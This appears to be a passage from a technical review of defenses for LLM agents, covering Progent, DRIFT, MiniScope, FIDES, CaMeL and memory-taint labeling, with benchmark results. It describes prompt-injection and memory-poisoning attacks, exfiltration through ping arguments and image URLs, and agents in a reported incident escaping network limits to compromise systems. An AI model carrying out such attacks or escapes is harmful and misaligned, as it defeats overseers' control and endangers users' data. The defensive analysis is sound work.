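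Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, called for policy languages that make this kind of reasoning possible. An agent's permissions have to change with each request, whereas a phone app does roughly the same things every day and can keep fixed permissions. For example, someone might ask an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarize it, which requires no right to comment. Starting again with an empty context would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

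### What the guarantee leaves out

Progent's developers call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement. Without approval, the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow. Every call Progent lets through was therefore permitted either by the first policy or by an expansion that someone approved. This holds even if an injection completely controls the model that proposes updates.

The guarantee does not cover the quality of the first policy. The solver only compares policies, so if the first one allows email to anyone, a later rule that allows email to the attacker counts as a narrowing. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, when working out permissions, left out some that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest. If the user pastes in a stranger's text, the attacker can influence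 the first policy.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the approver makes good decisions. Developers can set Progent to deny every expansion, approve every expansion or ask a person. Most of the published experiments use the approve-all setting to represent a careless user, and in that mode the guarantee offers no protection against an expansion. Requests for a person's approval should be infrequent, since only 6% of updates in one test were expansions.

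Finally, an attacker can misuse calls that the policy allows. In the to-do example, the rule lets the assistant email Maria but doesn't restrict what the message contains, so an injection could make the assistant send her the whole inbox or the wrong budget figures. The policy language also checks each call separately and has no condition for the number of calls, so the assistant could send Maria a thousand emails. Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an injection that makes the assistant give the user a false answer.

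An attacker could exploit the automatic narrowing. If an injection causes the policy model to remove a permission that the task needs, Progent applies the change without human approval, and the task stalls until someone approves restoring the permission. This is usually much less harmful than the theft of a user's emails.

The design should do better against some planted memories. In the *Trojan Hippo* attack, a stored instruction makes the assistant email the user's tax details to a stranger when the user asks a tax question. Answering that question doesn't require sending email, so a policy based only on the question would not allow it, and Progent would block the theft wherever the instruction came from. This protection is weaker when the task itself involves sending email, and it would fail if the policy model read the poisoned memory and a careless user approved the resulting policy.

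### Adding Progent to an existing agent

In library mode, a developer adds about ten lines to wrap the agent's tools in Progent's code. Progent has ready-made versions for LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

Progent's proxy mode is for people who can't change their agent's code. Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and its language model, and between the agent and its tool servers. The user only has to change the addresses the agent connects to, so this could work even with some closed-source products. The tool servers must use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

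Proxy mode does not cover tools that are built into the agent and don't go through MCP. This is a serious gap for a coding agent with a built-in terminal, which is probably its most dangerous tool. Library mode can cover built-in tools, but it requires being able to edit the agent.

### Other systems that write a policy for each task

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian designed at Google and describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), is the closest system to Progent. Like Progent, it has a model write rules for each request and uses ordinary code to enforce them. The model bases the rules on the request and any context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as the email addresses of the user's colleagues. This context can make the initial policy more precise than one based on the request alone. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English, so a person can check whether the rule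 matches its reason.

The policy model never reads untrusted results, which protects it from injections but leaves it unable to adapt to them. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it struggles with requests such as carrying out the tasks in a manager's email. In one test, they added an email in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca blocked the agent from forwarding those messages in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Forwarding may have been right in that case, but the policy had to allow it before anyone knew what the emails would ask for.

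Conseca's published example also shows that a small mistake in a rule can weaken it even when the software enforces it perfectly. The rule is meant to limit replies to work addresses, but it only checks that the recipient contains "@work.com", so an outside address with more text after those characters would pass. Progent's text patterns carry the same risk.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies more on models. A model plans the expected sequence of tool calls from the user's request, with a checklist of arguments for each call. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London and an injection changes the flight to one from London to New York, the arguments no longer match the checklist.

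When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT allows calls that only read data. A model judges whether calls that change data or contact someone else fit the user's request, and DRIFT asks the user about any that don't. DRIFT could therefore let the assistant email Maria without asking the user, which Progent would do only if set to approve expansions automatically. But DRIFT's decision depends on a model's judgment, and DRIFT has no equivalent of monotonic confinement.

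Allowing every tool call that appears only to read is risky, because opening a web page can send private data to an attacker in the page's address, as in the shopping attack that Wang and colleagues demonstrated with AgentVigil. DRIFT uses a model to sort tools into those that read, those that change data and those that contact outsiders, so one wrong label could let private data leak.

After each tool call, DRIFT also has another model look for instructions in the tool's output that conflict with the user's request, and a program masks them before the text enters the agent's memory. Progent does not attempt this, and Li and colleagues criticize it for leaving injected text in place, where it can influence later steps. Masking could also stop an injection that only changes the assistant's answer, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. However, the detecting model has to read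 the hostile text and can itself make mistakes.

### MiniScope's permission groups

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), from another Berkeley team working with IBM, avoids using a model to choose permissions. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an online account without sharing their password. Services such as Gmail already sort their functions into OAuth scopes, for example one that lets an app read email but not send it.

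The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to

minimize Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ

with the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it permits.

Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately can grant scopes the task doesn't need. Suppose a task needs functions *a* and *b*. One scope permits *a* and two unrelated functions, and another permits *a*, *b* and two more. Choosing separately grants the first scope for *a* and the second for *b*, although the second alone is enough. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one branch of its permissions.

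The user then decides whether to allow the new permissions once, for the session, always or not at all. MiniScope keeps the account credentials and gives the agent only a session token, so the agent can't bypass the check by contacting the service directly.

Counting functions is a crude way to measure risk. A scope that only allows deleting files may score lower than one that allows reading them in ten different ways. In Google Calendar, MiniScope scores access to public events higher than access to events in general, because the narrower-sounding scope supports more functions. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute another measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they do not discuss whether the lowest-scoring set of scopes is unique. If two sets have the same score but permit different extra functions, the measure gives no reason to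 prefer either.

Even so, the solver did better than models asked to choose the minimum permissions. Commercial models found the best set 70 to 83% of the time, and open models 20 to 34%. The solver also found that six real connectors, which link assistants to online services, had more access than they needed.

MiniScope's main weakness compared with Progent is that it does not check arguments. In the to-do example, the user would grant permission to send email so that the assistant could write to Maria. If the service uses the same scope for all outgoing mail, the assistant could then forward the inbox to the stranger without asking the user again. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks of this kind. MiniScope can catch an injection that needs a new permission, such as an instruction to delete an email when the user has only asked for a reply. In their published example, the user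 refuses the new permission and the whole task stops, including the legitimate reply.

### Following data instead of checking values

Progent can check that an email is going to Maria, but it does not track where its text came from. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. It blocks an action when the labels show that data would go where it must not, an approach called information-flow control.

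When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is labeled trusted only if both pieces were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two. Progent's rule would let the assistant send Maria the whole inbox, but FIDES, with accurate labels, would stop it because she is not an allowed reader of everyone else's mail.

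Once the model has read a stranger's email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so FIDES would have to block any important action. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in variables, which the planning model can refer to by name without seeing their contents. A second model with no tools can read a variable and answer questions about it.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The second model answers only yes or no, and the planning model sees that answer. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a false yes or supply a false date, but a one-word answer is too short to carry instructions to the planning model.

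A to-do list is harder, because the planning model has to know what the tasks are. The developer could label David's emails as trusted or give the second model a fixed menu of tasks to choose from. Without one of these, FIDES would block the task. Costa and colleagues judged that the next step depends on data the agent reads in 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 5% of its Workspace tasks. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its policies on completed 52.5%. Many of the failures were by design, because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The tests also left out the yes-or-no answers, which might have made some of these tasks possible.

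CaMeL, whose first author, Debenedetti, also led AgentDojo, separates planning from data in a similar way. As Tsai and Bagdasarian describe it, an isolated model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program, tracks untrusted data and checks each action against a policy. Li and colleagues object that people must write these policies by hand and that the plan is fixed before the agent has read anything. Fixing the plan this early prevents injections from adding steps, but it also means the plan can't include tasks from a to-do list the agent hasn't read yet.

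Christodorescu and colleagues see an advantage in writing the plan as code, because developers can analyze it with established security methods. They note that CaMeL and FIDES both need tools with clear meanings. Progent needs them too. A rule about sending email is easy to write, but a rule for an agent that clicks on points of a screen would require working out what each click does.

### What a developer has to rebuild

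| System | Where the check happens | What the developer has to add or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Around the tools | About ten lines of code, or new connection addresses |
| Conseca | Before each action | Hooks in the agent and a choice of trusted context |
| DRIFT | Before each call and after each result | A planner, a validator and a filter, all using models |
| MiniScope | Between the agent and online accounts | A map of each service's permissions and an agent that submits its plans |
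| FIDES | Inside the agent's planning loop | A new planner and labels for the data |
| CaMeL | In the interpreter that runs the plan | A new planner, an interpreter and handwritten policies |

For an email assistant already in use, Progent is the most practical starting point. The developer can add a high-priority generic rule that forbids forwarding mail outside the company, and have a person approve any policy expansion that involves sending. MiniScope could run alongside it and keep the account credentials away from the agent. FIDES suits a new assistant that handles medical or legal mail better, because sending the wrong content to a permitted recipient could do as much harm there as sending it to a stranger. However, its users would have to give up some tasks that depend on instructions in their email.

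## What tool-call policies stop, miss and cost

Progent checks each tool call against a policy that a language model writes for the task. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without attacks, the agent completed 76.3% of user tasks with Progent and 79.4% with no defense, a difference of three tasks out of 97. On ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the developers report that utility stayed about the same.

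Those figures come from the May 2026 version. The 2025 version, which had no solver to check policy updates, came close to them, and its published results are more detailed. The table shows the 2025 version's AgentDojo results with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model. Each cell gives the rate with no defense, then the rate with Progent.

| Environment | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
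|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 87.5% / 87.5% | 79.2% / 68.1% | 45.8% / 2.8% |
| Slack | 95.2% / 90.5% | 64.8% / 59.0% | 80.0% / 1.0% |
| Travel | 75.0% / 70.0% | 47.9% / 57.1% | 28.6% / 5.7% |
| Workspace | 70.0% / 67.5% | 36.3% / 60.4% | 28.8% / 0.4% |
| All | 79.4% / 76.3% | 53.4% / 61.2% | 41.2% / 2.2% |

When the agent was under attack, Progent helped it finish more of the users' tasks overall, probably because a hijacked agent often abandons the user's request. But the agent finished fewer banking and Slack tasks with Progent than without it, perhaps because an agent doesn't always return to the task after Progent blocks a call.

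Checking tool-call arguments clearly helped. A simpler defense, which has a model remove the tools a task doesn't need, left attack success at 8.4% and cut utility to 66.0%.

The starting rate of about 40% depends on the attack's wording as well as on the agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used another of AgentDojo's standard attacks on a GPT-4o agent and measured 14.1% without a runtime defense. It also found that AgentDojo's scorer counts some attacks as successful even when the defense blocks the harmful call. Progent's developers corrected such cases by hand, so comparisons between defenses depend on how each study counted them.

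### Four ways to handle policy updates

Progent's developers compared four settings for the changes that the policy model proposes during a task.

| Setting | First policy | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates off | Accepted | None | None | 2.5% |
| Deny automatically | Accepted | Applied | Denied | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve automatically | Accepted | Applied | Approved | 1.0% |
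| Manual approval | A person reviews it | Applied | A person reviews them | 0% |

The headline result comes from the third setting, so it mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. It does not test Progent's guarantee, which only rules out expansions that nobody approved. The first policy, written before the agent has read anything hostile, accounts for most of the drop in attack success, cutting it to 2.5%.

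Updates matter more for utility. In the 2025 tests, the agent completed 70.1% of tasks with the first policy alone and 76.3% with updates. Denying every expansion is safer, but it prevents the agent from completing tasks such as the emailed to-do list, where it learns only later which tools it needs.

The 0% for manual approval is encouraging, but besides clicking "yes" or "no", the reviewer checked the first policy and deleted inappropriate rules. Many users would lack the patience or knowledge to do that.

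Only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If a user gives the email assistant 30 requests a day and each leads to four updates, those 120 updates will require about seven approvals a day, or 36 in a five-day week. If expansions occur independently, about 22% of the user's requests will require at least one approval. This is manageable, but nearly all of those approvals will be harmless, and someone who starts giving them out of habit is effectively using the automatic setting.

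### Results with weaker policy models

In the 2025 version, the choice of policy model, which writes the rules, had a large effect. In the table, the agent is always GPT-4o and only the policy model changes. Each cell gives utility without attacks, then attack success.

| Policy model | First policy only | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% / 3.8% | 76.3% / 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1% / 4.0% | 76.3% / 2.9% |
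| o3-mini | 63.9% / 3.2% | 63.9% / 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% / 3.2% | 62.9% / 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.8% / 2.5% | 64.9% / 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% / 2.1% | 64.9% / 19.4% |

All six models wrote a good first policy, but updates by the four weaker ones made the agent less secure. With Llama, attack success rose ninefold while the agent completed three more tasks. This is probably because the first policy depends only on the user's request, while updating it requires the model to read text containing an injection and not follow it. The 2026 version did better, with attack success below 5% for every policy model its developers tried.

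Other groups have found the same weakness, including Li and colleagues, who developed the rival system DRIFT. They found Progent and DRIFT comparable with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 9.4% of the time against Progent and 1.4% against DRIFT on AgentDojo, and 15.8% and 4.8% on ASB. They attribute the gap to Progent's open-ended updates, which require the model to decide both when to change the policy and what the new one should be.

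Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as both agent and policy model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but utility without attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. This 16.7-point loss is far larger than the three-point loss in the developers' own tests. However, the study used only 16 tasks, so the true loss could be from about 4 to 31 points.

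Of the 16 attacks that got through, nine occurred when the user asked to pay a bill "like last month", three when the user asked to pay a bill stored in a file, and four when the user asked for a refund to someone in the transaction history. None of these requests included the account number to pay, so a policy based on the request cannot restrict the recipient, and the attacker's account number passes.

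Yu and colleagues' own system converts an organization's written policy into fixed rules before the agent runs. One rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker, with utility of 70.8%. It also blocked the legitimate payment in the bill-file task, because that account number appears only in the file. In 8 of 288 cases, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule allows. A fixed rule can be safer when the request is vague, but it blocks a genuine new supplier as well as a false one if both appear only in an untrusted file.

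### Other agents and frameworks

GPT-4o still wrote the policies in the 2025 version, which cut attack success from 34.2% to 3.5% for an o3-mini agent and left utility unchanged at 63.9%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attack success fell from 7.2% to 1.0% and utility from 87.6% to 83.5%. The 2026 tests added Claude Sonnet 4. Its attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%, with little or no loss of utility.

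Progent's developers also moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers to test agents built with existing software. They used Progent's library mode for LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and its proxy mode for the coding agent OpenHands. Attack success fell to around 1% in each, and the developers report that utility was well preserved. They then tested a team of seven AutoGen agents, in which a coordinator passed work to six specialists. The team's utility was slightly lower than a single agent's even without Progent. Adding Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked and left utility about the same.

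These results are good evidence that Progent can be added to different agents, but weaker evidence about current models, because the agent models named in the tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models already resist AgentDojo's bare instructions at least 97% of the time, so any defense has less room to improve on that suite.

### When the attacker's tool looks legitimate

In most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB, the policy model allowed the attacker's tool because its name and description were much like a legitimate tool's and it seemed relevant to the task. Progent's developers argue that a person would struggle too without knowing in advance which tools to trust.

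Handwritten rules reduced attack success to 0%. In the 2025 tests, utility under attack was 69.4% with those rules and 71.1% with no defense. These attacks were easy to block because the attacker in ASB always needs a separate tool, and a developer who knows which tools are genuine can forbid all the others. The result still suggests an easy precaution, which is to keep a fixed list of approved tools that the policy model can never add to.

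### Attacks on the policy updates

A clever attacker would target the policy model as well as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned that policy updates could loosen the 2025 version's rules. The results with Llama and Qwen support this warning, even though the attacks in those tests did not target the updates.

The developers had tried three attacks on the model that writes the policies, in this case GPT-4o. One was meant to prevent policy updates, and the other two were meant to get the model to allow the attacker's tool call, one in general terms and the other in specific terms. On average, the attacks succeeded 1.3%, 4.0% and 2.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary attack, and utility under attack stayed between 63.0% and 65.7%. Success rates were higher in some areas, reaching 12.5% for the general version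 in banking and 10.0% for the specific one in travel.

The 2026 version addresses the criticism by using the solver to flag every new permission for approval. The developers also tested another adaptive attack in which users approve permissions they shouldn't, and report that Progent still reduced attack success substantially.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports an independent test of Progent on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack used a single template, so a proper search for attacks might succeed more often.

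The solver can prove that an update adds a permission but cannot determine whether the user's task needs it, so the separate model that the critics suggested for evaluating updates would still be a useful addition.

### Stopping the effect of a poisoned memory

Progent's developers also tested its 2025 version against AgentPoison on the health-records agent, where poisoned examples in the agent's memory lead it to call a function that erases the database.

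A rule that forbids the erase function blocks the call whatever prompted it, even if the trigger retrieves the poisoned examples and the model imitates them. The developer doesn't have to find the malicious entry or recognize the trigger, which is a major advantage when the poison is two records among 700. But the rule has to cover every route to the database. This agent writes and runs code, so a check on the erase function alone would miss code that deletes the records another way.

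The entry also stays in memory. Each time a request contains the trigger, the agent may again attempt the blocked deletion instead of answering the user. The attacker could also choose a goal that the policy allows. In the MINJA attack, the agent returns the wrong patient's prescriptions using the same lookup function it needs for ordinary work.

### Harm within the rules

Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. One example is preference manipulation, in which an attacker gets the agent to choose their product from several valid options. If the user asks for a phone screen protector, the policy has to allow the agent to buy one, and it cannot distinguish a fair choice from a biased one.

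Tool-call policies also cannot stop false answers, because these need no tool call. Systems that act through a graphical interface are another gap. The developers suggest limiting clicks to certain regions of the screen, but a region that holds a harmless button may later hold a payment button.

A permitted call that sounds harmless can also leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers but allowed "ping", a command that tests a connection, without asking. A malicious instruction in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it asked ping to look up, which sent them to the attacker. A stricter rule on ping's arguments could have stopped this, but only if someone had realized that ping could carry secrets.

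In another of its cases, a planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac app send every later conversation to an attacker. The app did this by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text. A policy that covers only named tools would have missed this attack, because displaying an image is not a tool call.

### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The program may request anything, but separate software controls what it gets. That software, the policy and the isolation around the agent must stay secure even if the model is hijacked, makes a mistake or pursues goals of its own.

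The argument is that relying on the model alone has two weaknesses. The model has to interpret what the user meant to authorize, and ordinary language is often ambiguous. Also, while a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same call, a model's behavior varies between runs and with small changes in the input, so an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attack success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

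Two experiments tested policy enforcement on the assumption that the model had already failed to resist an attack. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), an operating-system kernel gave an agent access only to the functions its task needed. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the fooled model attempted 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel refused them all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run after its first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on how easily the model could be fooled. The paper traced four failures to rules missing from the policy. Both designs test enforcement much better than an ordinary injection does, because a robust model may never attempt the forbidden call. However, even perfect enforcement cannot block a harmful call that the policy allows.

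A common objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any enclosure. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards off, used a shared package service to get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the enclosure was incomplete, because the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. This diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to cover every route in a large system. Progent's proxy mode has a similar gap when an agent has a built-in terminal.

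The paper's cases suggest that limiting tools addresses only part of the problem. It links all 11 attacks in its summary to uncontrolled flows of information, but only six to excessive permissions. It also considers writing policies an unsolved problem. No formal test can establish that a set of rules matches a request in ordinary language, and having a model write the rules brings back some of the uncertainty they were meant to remove.

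The gate can't prevent false answers or the misuse of permitted calls, but a more robust model is less likely to produce them. This is a strong reason to harden the model as well, which the paper supports as long as security does not depend on it alone. In Progent's 2026 tests, attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 4.8% of the time without Progent and 0.3% with it. Robustness matters at least as much in the model that writes the policy, since Llama's updates removed much of the protection its first policy had provided.

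## Controlling what enters memory and what it can trigger

A tool-call policy such as Progent's can block the email that a poisoned memory entry triggers, but the entry stays in memory and can still distort the assistant's answers. Other defenses control what the program stores in memory, what it retrieves, or what the agent may do after retrieving it.

### Why a filter on tool results misses a stored instruction

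Many injection defenses inspect or clean the text that tools return, so they miss an instruction planted by the Trojan Hippo attack when it reappears weeks later in the system prompt. Piet and colleagues point out that training a model to prioritize the system prompt over tool results can make this worse, because the model may then give the planted text more weight.

Examining each session separately doesn't help much either. Planting the entry looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Many agents also store a summary instead of the original text. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that the model writes this summary itself, so the wording can't reveal that a stranger supplied the content. Detecting that requires a record of the content's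 origin.

### MPBench and the four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory:

- **Instruction:** the agent stores something because a text tells it to.
- **Standing policy:** the system prompt asks the model to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction:** when a conversation gets too long or ends, the model condenses it into memory.
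- **Skill creation:** the agent turns a completed task into a procedure it can reuse.

An outsider can exploit all four. Under a standing policy, a document can do this without a command, for example by stating, as a fact about the office network, that users should re-enter their passwords at a certain address. With compaction, an outsider can repeat a false claim so that it looks important enough to keep.

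Their benchmark, MPBench (June 2026), has 3,240 attack cases. They ran it on two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that reached memory, the share of those entries that influenced a later session, and the product of the two.

| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | Instruction | 18% / 44% / 8% | 43% / 86% / 37% |
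| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | Instruction | 68% / 14% / 9% | 76% / 93% / 70% |
| Repeated false claim | Compaction | 45% / 11% / 5% | 85% / 70% / 59% |
| False fact | Standing policy | 8% / 6% / 0.5% | 65% / 42% / 27% |
| Fake record of a past success | Standing policy | 32% / 12% / 4% | 73% / 35% / 26% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | Skill creation | not supported | 58% / 62% / 36% |

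On average, about 5% of attacks worked from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from the surrounding program. Hermes saves material more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. The exact rates may not carry over to other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers also supplied the hostile text in a block labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

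Dash and colleagues then tried four existing injection defenses, including DataFilter, which Wagner co-wrote, and PromptArmor, which Song co-wrote. The table separates attacks with visible signs, such as a command or heavy repetition, from those that look like ordinary information.

| Defense | Detected, visible signs | Detected, no visible signs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
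| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

DataFilter flagged harmless cases more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor did best, but it runs a 70-billion-parameter model and still missed more than half of the attacks that had no visible signs.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks didn't help. That conclusion is a little too strong, since retraining PIGuard raised its detection of the less visible attacks from 18% to 47%, though false alarms rose to 5%. But a false statement about the office network can look exactly like a true one, so there are limits to what a more careful reading of the text can catch. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, a record of each entry's source, and monitoring of stored entries.

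### Three limits on storage

Piet and colleagues tested four defenses in the email assistant, rerunning their automatic search for attack emails against each one. The table shows attack success after 100 ordinary sessions, first for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then for GPT-5-mini.

| Defense | Explicit list | Mem0 | RAG | Sliding context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
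| Store only the user's words | not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Block writes after untrusted reading | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Shorten entries | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | not applicable |
| Label entries by source | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

One defense stores only the user's messages, dropping the assistant's replies and all tool results, to try to keep the attacker's text out of memory. This doesn't work with the explicit list, because the model writes the entries and an injection can control what it writes. The main drawback is that the assistant's own suggestions aren't saved. If it draws up a study plan on Monday, it probably can't find the plan on Friday. With RAG, success on such tasks fell from 95% to 25% for Gemini and from 100% to 0% for GPT-5-mini.

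This defense also assumes that the user's messages are the user's own words. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put a company's text into the user's message, so the program would store it.

Blocking memory writes after the assistant reads untrusted content also targets storage. When the assistant reads or searches the inbox, the program sets a flag and refuses every memory update until the session ends. Rehberger planted a false memory in Gemini by making it wait for the user's next reply, and a flag that lasted the whole session would have stopped him. But the flag also keeps the assistant from saving anything the user tells it after it opens the inbox, so someone who starts every session by checking email would have an assistant with almost no memory. With Gemini, success on tasks that relied on remembering information from such sessions fell to zero in every memory design.

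The remaining 5% against Gemini is one case out of 20. One attack also succeeded against Gemini with no long-term memory, so these cases may not involve memory. The assistant may have reread the hostile email, which was presumably still in the inbox.

Shortening entries is meant to disrupt retrieval. The program limits each entry to 80 characters, which may separate the topic to watch for from the instruction to send data, or cut one of them off. This was the weakest defense because an attacker can write a shorter instruction. It made no difference with Gemini's explicit list. Its side effects are also harder to predict. With Gemini and RAG, the success rate for answering an email using facts from an earlier session fell from 100% to 70%, while simple recall was unaffected.

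The zeros in the table are uncertain, since no successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Only the labeling defense has a proof.

### Labels that follow data into memory

Labeling entries by source is a simple form of information-flow control, and it blocks the last step of the attack, sending the data out. FIDES labels individual pieces of data. Piet and colleagues label whole sessions and memory entries as either clean or tainted, and the surrounding program enforces four rules:

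1. Every session starts clean. It becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted entry.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Anything the program saves during a tainted session gets a permanent tainted label.
4. In a tainted session, the program blocks the tools for sending, replying and forwarding.

Here is how these rules would work for a user of the email assistant who receives a hostile message on Monday.

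| Event | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the assistant reads the hostile email aloud to the user | Becomes tainted | The program stores the text with a tainted label |
| The user asks it to reply to Maria, "See you at 4" | Tainted | Blocked, so the user has to send the reply by hand |
| Friday: the user asks it to email Maria a date, and the memory search returns only clean notes | Clean | Sent |
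| The user mentions their income and asks about tax, and the search returns the planted entry | Becomes tainted | The hostile instruction is now in the model's input |
| The model tries to email the user's message to the attacker | Tainted | Blocked |
| The user asks it to email the tax advice to an accountant | Tainted | Also blocked |

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the attack succeeds on Friday. The program must have allowed an email to go out, so by rule 4 the session was clean. But the model could follow the planted instruction only if the program had retrieved it. That instruction came from the inbox, so the program labeled it tainted on Monday under rules 1 to 3, and retrieving it tainted Friday's session. The session can't be both clean and tainted, so the attack can't have succeeded.

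This argument holds regardless of how the model reacts to the injection, but only if the developer lists every tool that reads outside content and every route by which data can leave. A list of email tools, for example, would miss the route in an app that loads images from the web, like the ChatGPT app described earlier. The policy also only blocks sending data, so a planted memory could still make the assistant recommend a particular bank.

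Taint can also accumulate. The program shows the explicit list in full at every turn, so under these rules one tainted entry would block sending in every later session until someone deleted it.

In the tests, the labels reduced the success rate to zero on two kinds of task: replying to an email with words the user supplies, and replying with information remembered from an inbox session. Piet and colleagues expected the policy to block a third kind, in which the assistant answers an email using facts from an earlier clean session, but Gemini with RAG succeeded at these tasks 100% of the time. Perhaps those tests accepted a draft, or the assistant never opened the inbox in that session. A developer should assume that real tasks of this kind will fail.

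### Averages that hide a lost ability

Piet and colleagues measured utility separately for seven kinds of task, then combined the scores using both the arithmetic mean and the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean gives low scores much more influence.

Suppose a defense leaves an assistant with success rates of 100%, 100% and 10% on three kinds of task:

arithmetic mean = (100 + 100 + 10) / 3 = 70%

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/10) = 25%

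An assistant that scored 70% on all three would get 70% on both measures. If the 10% fell to zero, the arithmetic mean would still be a respectable 67%, but the harmonic mean would be zero. (Dividing by zero is undefined, but the harmonic mean approaches zero as any one score does.)

For Gemini with RAG, two defenses, storing only the user's words and shortening entries, have the same arithmetic mean of 89%. The first has a lower harmonic mean, 70% compared with 88%, because its damage is concentrated on one kind of task.

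The harmonic mean stops being useful once any score reaches zero, because it is then zero whether the assistant has lost one ability or five. Gemini with a sliding context scores zero even without a defense, because it can't recall facts from about a million tokens earlier.

### Matching the defense to the work

A developer who knows how people use an assistant can weight the scores accordingly:

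weighted utility = Σ (share of use × success rate)

where the sum runs over the seven kinds of task. Piet and colleagues proposed weights for three types of use. The table applies them to the published scores for Gemini with RAG.

| Defense | Attack success | Mostly recall | Balanced | Mostly email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only the user's words | 5% | 87% | 94% | 90% |
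| Block writes after untrusted reading | 5% | 91% | 82% | 72% |
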